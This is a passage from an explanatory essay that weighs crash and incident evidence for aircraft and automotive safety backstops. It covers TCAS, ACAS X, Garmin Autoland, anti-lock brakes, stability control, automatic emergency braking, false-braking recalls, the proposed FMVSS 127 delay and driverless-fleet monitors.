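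These ratios therefore depend heavily on what pilots do. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots start to manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports radar data from near Boston on how pilots responded to instructions to climb. Only 13 per cent responded as assumed. Another 63 per cent went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent went the opposite way.

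Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to climb. Most TCAS instructions occur in encounters that would have ended safely anyway, so compliance may be better when a collision is imminent. Even so, if a quarter of crews in the invented example ignored their instructions and the rest followed them, the risk ratio would rise from 0.12 to 0.34 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12). It would rise further if some crews manoeuvred the opposite way.

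TCAS issues no instructions to climb or descend very close to the ground, because a descent there could be fatal and many aircraft are legitimately near each other. On 29 January 2025, an airliner about to land in Washington collided with an Army helicopter at about 300 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. TCAS had alerted the airliner's crew to the traffic about 20 seconds earlier, but the airliner was too low for the system to issue instructions for avoiding it.

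ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a table that engineers compute in advance. They assign penalties to collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversed instructions, then use a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to find the instruction with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) presents this as a way to reduce both collisions and unnecessary alerts. ACAS X can allow for pilots who respond late or not at all, but its calculated benefit depends on how accurately the model represents pilots and traffic.

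The safety records of ground-proximity warnings and TCAS apply only partly to a backstop over a learned controller, because both systems mostly instruct a pilot. The pilot can ignore a false warning, which makes false interventions less harmful, but can also ignore a true one. If a backstop takes control automatically, the pilot can do neither. Some Airbus aircraft already let the autopilot follow TCAS instructions, which removes the pilot's delay but still lets the pilot take over.

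Auto GCAS is a closer match because it acts by itself. However, it usually backs up a human pilot, and a pilot's loss of consciousness does not affect the terrain map. A learned controller that uses the same map and position data as its backstop could fly into a mountain missing from the map without the backstop intervening.

### Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland, meant for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, also takes full control. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway.

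Garmin confirmed that Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver. *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (Aviation A2Z, 2025) reports that the aircraft had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers and suddenly lost cabin pressure, but both pilots remained conscious and capable. They put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Many early reports said that the pilot was incapacitated, as Autoland had broadcast in its automatic radio messages, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, corrected this.

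Loss of cabin pressure is a sensible trigger because pilots can lose consciousness before they realise they are short of oxygen, and a system that waited for proof of incapacity could act too late. The pilots on this flight could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so it is not a clear case of lives saved. The main source for their condition is the operator's account. The NTSB was still collecting information to decide whether the event qualified for an investigation, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

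The landing shows that the backup controller can complete its whole task in a real emergency, from choosing a runway to stopping on it. But one success is weak evidence of how often it would do so, because a system that failed in half of all emergencies would have had a 50% chance of the same result.

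## Road crash statistics for automatic braking and stability systems

Researchers can detect much smaller effects of safety systems in cars than in aircraft. Cars crash millions of times a year in the United States alone, and manufacturers have sold many models both with and without a given system.

Three widely used systems act on a car's controls without the driver's consent. *Anti-lock brakes* (ABS) ease the driver's braking when a wheel is about to lock. *Electronic stability control* brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and *automatic emergency braking* slows or stops the car for an obstacle ahead. With all three, the driver is the primary controller. Emergency braking is a full backstop, while the other two correct the driver's commands, as a barrier-function filter does.

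### Anti-lock brakes and the Munich taxis

A car with locked front wheels slides straight ahead, whichever way the driver steers. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) detect a wheel that is slowing too quickly, then release and reapply its brake many times a second. On test tracks, cars with ABS generally stopped in a shorter distance on wet roads than cars without it, and could steer around an obstacle while braking hard. They needed more distance to stop on loose gravel, where a locked wheel digs in and slows the car.

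The first crash statistics for antilock brakes (ABS) were disappointing. In a 1994 evaluation for NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Charles Kahane found that cars with ABS had 24 per cent fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, also found extra deaths among occupants of cars with ABS in crash data up to 1995. The extra deaths no longer appeared in data for 1996 to 1998.

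Kahane and Dang re-examined the question for NHTSA in 2009, using many more years of crash data. They concluded that ABS had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. It prevented some deaths among pedestrians and in wet-road collisions, but an increase in fatal run-off-road crashes offset this. ABS reduced non-fatal crashes by 6 per cent for cars and 8 per cent for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles.

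One possible reason is that drivers took more risks, the overcompensation that Sagan described. The best-known evidence comes from Aschenbrenner and Biehl's study of a Munich taxi company, which compared otherwise similar cabs with and without ABS. The company's cabs had 747 accidents over three years. The cabs with ABS had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been due to chance. They had fewer accidents in which the taxi driver was at fault and more in which someone else was.

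Sensors hidden in 20 of the cabs recorded extremely hard braking more often in those with ABS. Observers rode as ordinary passengers on 113 trips, without knowing which cabs had ABS. They noted sharper cornering, less accurate lane-keeping and more conflicts with other traffic in the cabs that had it. Accidents fell after the company began charging drivers for part of the repairs and threatening to dismiss those with the worst records.

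This is good evidence of overcompensation, because the observers compared drivers doing the same job in the same city at the same time. A later study of taxis in Oslo found that those with ABS followed the car in front more closely but were not driven faster. Neither study shows that riskier driving explains the run-off-road deaths. If drivers were becoming overconfident, the problem should have grown as they got used to the brakes, but the extra deaths in the IIHS data disappeared.

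Drivers' unfamiliarity with ABS fits that pattern better. Many had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which defeats ABS, and some probably let go when the pedal began to shudder. Others may have steered too hard in a panic, and because ABS kept the wheels from locking, the car turned and left the road instead of sliding straight ahead. Researchers have not settled how much each behavior contributed.

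Track tests also didn't cover most of the ways people die in cars. A test driver knows the emergency is coming, brakes as hard as possible and keeps the pedal down. ABS doesn't activate if the driver never brakes, as when someone has fallen asleep or hasn't noticed a pedestrian.

### Electronic stability control

Stability control uses much of the same hardware but doesn't need the driver to brake. It uses the steering angle and speed to calculate how fast the car should be turning, then compares the result with the actual rate measured by a sensor. If the tail is sliding outwards, the system brakes the outer front wheel, which pulls the nose back. If the front is sliding wide, it usually brakes the inner rear wheel. It can also cut engine power.

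In a 2007 analysis for NHTSA, Dang found that stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 36 per cent for cars and 63 per cent for light trucks (the American category that includes pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles). Fatal rollovers fell by 70 per cent for cars and 88 per cent for light trucks. In 2011 Sivinski updated the analysis with more data and found smaller but still large effects. Fatal crashes that began with a rollover fell by 56 per cent for cars and 74 per cent for light trucks. In a 2010 study for IIHS, Farmer found that stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by 49 per cent and fatal crashes with other vehicles by 20 per cent.

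Buyers who paid extra for stability control may already have been more careful drivers, which could explain part of the benefit. But careful driving should reduce most kinds of crash, and the largest reductions were in skids and rollovers, which the system was built to prevent. The estimates also consistently show a large effect on these crashes, which was never true of ABS.

Drivers seem less likely to compensate for stability control than for ABS by driving less carefully, because most of them rarely feel stability control working. A driver can try out ABS at a wet junction and learn that the car stops well, but few drivers deliberately skid to test stability control.

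The United States required stability control on all new light vehicles from the 2012 model year. NHTSA estimated that the system saved more than 1,900 lives in 2015, but it calculated that figure by multiplying the earlier percentages by the number of equipped vehicles on the road. Researchers can hardly repeat the original comparison on recent models because almost all of them have the system.

### Emergency braking and rear-end crashes

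Of the three systems, automatic emergency braking is the most similar to the example of the car approaching a wall. Cameras, radar or both detect an obstacle, and the car brakes if the driver doesn't. Uber had switched off such a system on the car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

The largest study of automatic braking's effect on injuries is PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). PARTS is a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, run by the non-profit MITRE. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. PARTS matched these with police reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash between 2016 and 2023.

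The records don't include how far each car had travelled, so PARTS compared how often cars ran into the vehicle ahead, which emergency braking should prevent, with how often they were hit from behind, which their own emergency braking should not affect. The number of times they were hit from behind is a rough measure of how much the cars were on the road. If cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind, and equipped cars do so only 500 times, the estimated reduction is 50 per cent. PARTS also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other differences.

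| Severity of rear-end crash | Reduction with emergency braking | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The smaller effect on the worst crashes may be due to high speeds and impaired drivers, which PARTS notes the systems were not designed to handle. There were too few fatal crashes to analyse separately. The injury figures also do not separate crashes that the braking prevented from crashes that it made milder.

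PARTS uses crashes in which cars are hit from behind to estimate how much those cars are on the road. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind, and counting that crash as a sign of more driving would make the braking system look more effective than it is. If emergency braking made a car 5 per cent more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead would be 46.6 per cent instead of 49.1. PARTS cites a separate analysis based on the mileage of individual vehicles that supports its choice of comparison, so the error is probably not large.

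Newer systems appear to work better. The reduction in all rear-end crashes was 45.5 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 per cent for 2021 to 2023. (The study's summary gives 44 and 53 per cent.) But few cars built after 2019 lack emergency braking, so PARTS had no good comparison group for them. It compared them with unequipped 2019 cars, then subtracted the improvement that newer cars would have shown without emergency braking if the trend among older unequipped cars had continued. Some of the rise could come from that assumption. The improvement for serious and fatal crashes was not statistically significant.

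Automatic emergency braking prevented a smaller share of rear-end crashes in the dark, in bad weather and on roads that were not dry. It was also less effective for older drivers, full-size pickups and fleet vehicles. PARTS had data on whether a car was built with the system but not on whether it was switched on, so these results measure the effect of having the system, whether or not it was in use.

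In the same study, cars with only a lane-departure warning had no significant reduction in single-vehicle crashes off the road. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5.3 per cent fewer such crashes, and 9.2 per cent fewer with moderate or worse injuries. This is consistent with cases in which pilots ignored terrain warnings, but the estimates for the two kinds of car are close enough that the difference could be small. Many drivers also switch lane-keeping off.

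### Pedestrians in the dark

The results for pedestrians are much weaker. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian-detecting emergency braking had 8.5 per cent fewer frontal crashes that injured pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles (confidence interval 3.6 to 13.2 per cent). For serious and fatal injuries, the estimated reduction was 10 per cent, but it could plausibly be as low as 1.5 per cent. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports an earlier PARTS estimate of 9 per cent, but that estimate used the same vehicle records, so it does not independently confirm the result.

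IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported a larger effect, with reductions of 27 per cent in pedestrian crashes and 30 per cent in pedestrian crashes with injuries. The underlying study, Cicchino's *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compared vehicles with and without the system among models that offered it as an option. It analysed crashes per insured vehicle and also made the kind of comparison that PARTS later used.

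PARTS's confidence interval excludes 27 per cent, so the gap between the two studies is hard to attribute to chance. People who chose the option may have driven more carefully, which would inflate the IIHS figure. PARTS included cyclists and covered more models, and some of its comparison cars already had emergency braking for vehicles. If those systems sometimes reacted to a pedestrian, the PARTS figure would be too low. Either explanation could account for part of the gap, but their effects can't be separated using either study.

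The IIHS result by time of day is more relevant to judging automatic braking as a backup. At night on roads without streetlights, cars with and without the system had the same risk of hitting a pedestrian. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that, in the same study, the odds of a pedestrian crash were about a third lower with the system on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph, but no lower on roads with limits of 50 mph and above.

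Track tests suggest that darkness is still a problem for newer systems. The American motoring organisation AAA found that recent cars failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40 per cent of the time after dark, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). High-visibility clothing sometimes made detection less likely. These tests can't measure how many real crashes this causes, but they reveal a specific weakness that crash reports would miss.

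The driver and the camera have trouble seeing in the same conditions, so automatic braking helps least when a driver is most likely to miss a pedestrian. A sensor that detects body heat could help in those conditions.

### Braking for no reason

Police reports rarely establish that a car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there. The evidence on false interventions comes mostly from owners' complaints, recalls and defect inquiries.

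In 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their emergency braking could act too early. TFLcar, a motoring website, reports that Hyundai received 376 reports of sudden braking between October 2024 and April 2026. In four cases another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, and four people were injured. The cause was software that Hyundai had made too sensitive to vehicles ahead, not a broken part, and the remedy was recalibrated software. The change should reduce false interventions but could increase missed ones, and nobody will know by how much until the cars have been on the road for some time.

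The Paccar recall of November 2026 had a different cause. Radar software on some Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks failed to save its settings and reverted to a default that placed the radar too far to the left. The truck could then treat a slow vehicle in the next lane as if it were directly ahead. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* reports that the recall covered more than 6,000 trucks, although Paccar thought only 0.1 per cent of them had the fault. The company had received eight reports, with no injuries.

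Two older inquiries involve more serious harm. In April 2024 NHTSA expanded an investigation of about 3 million Hondas. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* gives a total of 2,876 complaints. NHTSA's opening document, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate to the alleged defect". For Freightliner and Western Star trucks, Land Line reports 24 crashes, 13 alleged injuries and one death among hundreds of reports. Another Land Line article says that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane, but it mentions only 18 complaints, so the size of the problem is unclear.

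The largest number of complaints concerned sudden slowing that happened only while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driver-assistance function was controlling the car's speed. In its closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA counted 25,900 such incidents among 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022, and called the problem "separate and distinct" from emergency braking. It was therefore an error by the primary controller, not a false intervention by a backup system, and the driver corrected it, usually by pressing the accelerator.

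The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA found no crashes and closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, citing the low hazard, but said it had not ruled out a defect. Some of Tesla's data matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. After software updates in early 2022, reports eventually fell to 19 in 2025.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

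Complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake for no reason. Tesla had 37 reported incidents per 1,000 cars, compared with about 0.9 for the recalled Hyundais, but the Teslas were not necessarily 40 times as likely to slow down unexpectedly. Most of the Tesla reports came from the manufacturer, and NHTSA noticed that owner complaints rose with a recall, the opening of its inquiry and press coverage. Many drivers never report a brief slowdown, and others report several.

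Four of Hyundai's 376 reports of false braking involved a crash, or about 1 in 94, as did about 1 in 61 of Honda's. These shares are close to the 1 in 100 in the earlier example of a monitored car, where the benefit of a backstop easily outweighed frequent false alarms. The true shares are probably lower, because drivers are more likely to report false braking when it causes a crash.

Equipped vehicles in the PARTS study ran into the vehicle ahead 115,223 times. If the system prevented 49.1 per cent of such crashes, they would have had about 226,000 without it, so it prevented about 111,000 across 16 states. By the same rough calculation, about 10,400 fewer crashes caused a moderate or worse injury.

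The Honda and Hyundai false-braking cases together include 51 reported crashes nationwide. This count and the figures for automatic braking's benefit cover different vehicles and years, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. Still, false braking would cancel the benefit only if the great majority of the crashes it causes went unreported. The evidence strongly favours automatic braking in ordinary cars, but less clearly in heavy trucks, because PARTS studied only light vehicles and a truck's braking varies with its load.

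### The proposed delay to the American standard

Most new American cars already have automatic emergency braking because 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily. A federal standard, FMVSS 127, would require it to work much better. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. It would also have to brake automatically for vehicles at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph.

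On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate, two years later than planned. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. In the proposal, which Land Line quotes, NHTSA is also concerned that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them.

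Until NHTSA adopts this proposal, the date in its *Final Rule Automatic Emergency Braking Systems Light Vehicles* remains 1 September 2029. NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after publication and has asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops.

A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and 48 metres from 62 mph. To avoid a collision at the higher speed, an automatic braking system must start braking when the obstacle is six times as far away. At that distance, the obstacle is harder to identify and the driver still has time to steer around it, so the car will more often brake when it doesn't need to unless the sensors improve.

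Carmakers have an interest in making this argument, but it is reasonable. Their trade association sued to block the standard in 2025, and its head said that cars meeting it would drive unpredictably and erratically, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report on Boursorama. Safety campaigners call the delay unnecessary. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes their complaint that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars that themselves depend on automatic braking.

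NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right and no carmaker meets the standard early, a two-year delay would lead to roughly 720 more deaths over the lifetimes of the cars sold in those two years. Some carmakers will probably meet at least part of the standard early, so the number should be lower. Better data on false braking would also show whether the estimate leaves out a significant harm.

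### What driverless fleets can show

Companies that run driverless taxis publish their own crash comparisons. The best known, published in 2025 by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, which makes those crashes difficult to compare, but they seldom fail to report serious ones.

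These results are good evidence about the whole system, which includes the sensors, the learned planner, the onboard monitor that checks the planner's paths, the remote staff and the choice of where to drive. They don't show how much the monitor contributes. A fleet whose planner almost never proposes a dangerous path could have the same crash rate as a fleet whose planner often does but whose monitor catches nearly all of those mistakes.

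Researchers could compare cars that had automatic emergency braking with cars that didn't. No company is likely to run half its driverless cars without a safety monitor, and doing so would be hard to defend. Comparing successive software versions doesn't isolate the monitor's effect either, because a new version usually changes the planner as well.

Companies could instead publish how often the monitor rejects a path and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed each rejected path. They could then estimate how many crashes the monitor prevented and how often it intervened unnecessarily. This would not reveal obstacles that both the planner and the monitor missed, unless someone checked the recordings by eye or with a separate perception system.

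False interventions are just as hard to identify in published crash counts. Land Line reports that Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, found driverless cars stopping abruptly for no reason. When another driver hits one, the crash is included in the company's total, but the total doesn't show whether the planner or the monitor stopped the car.
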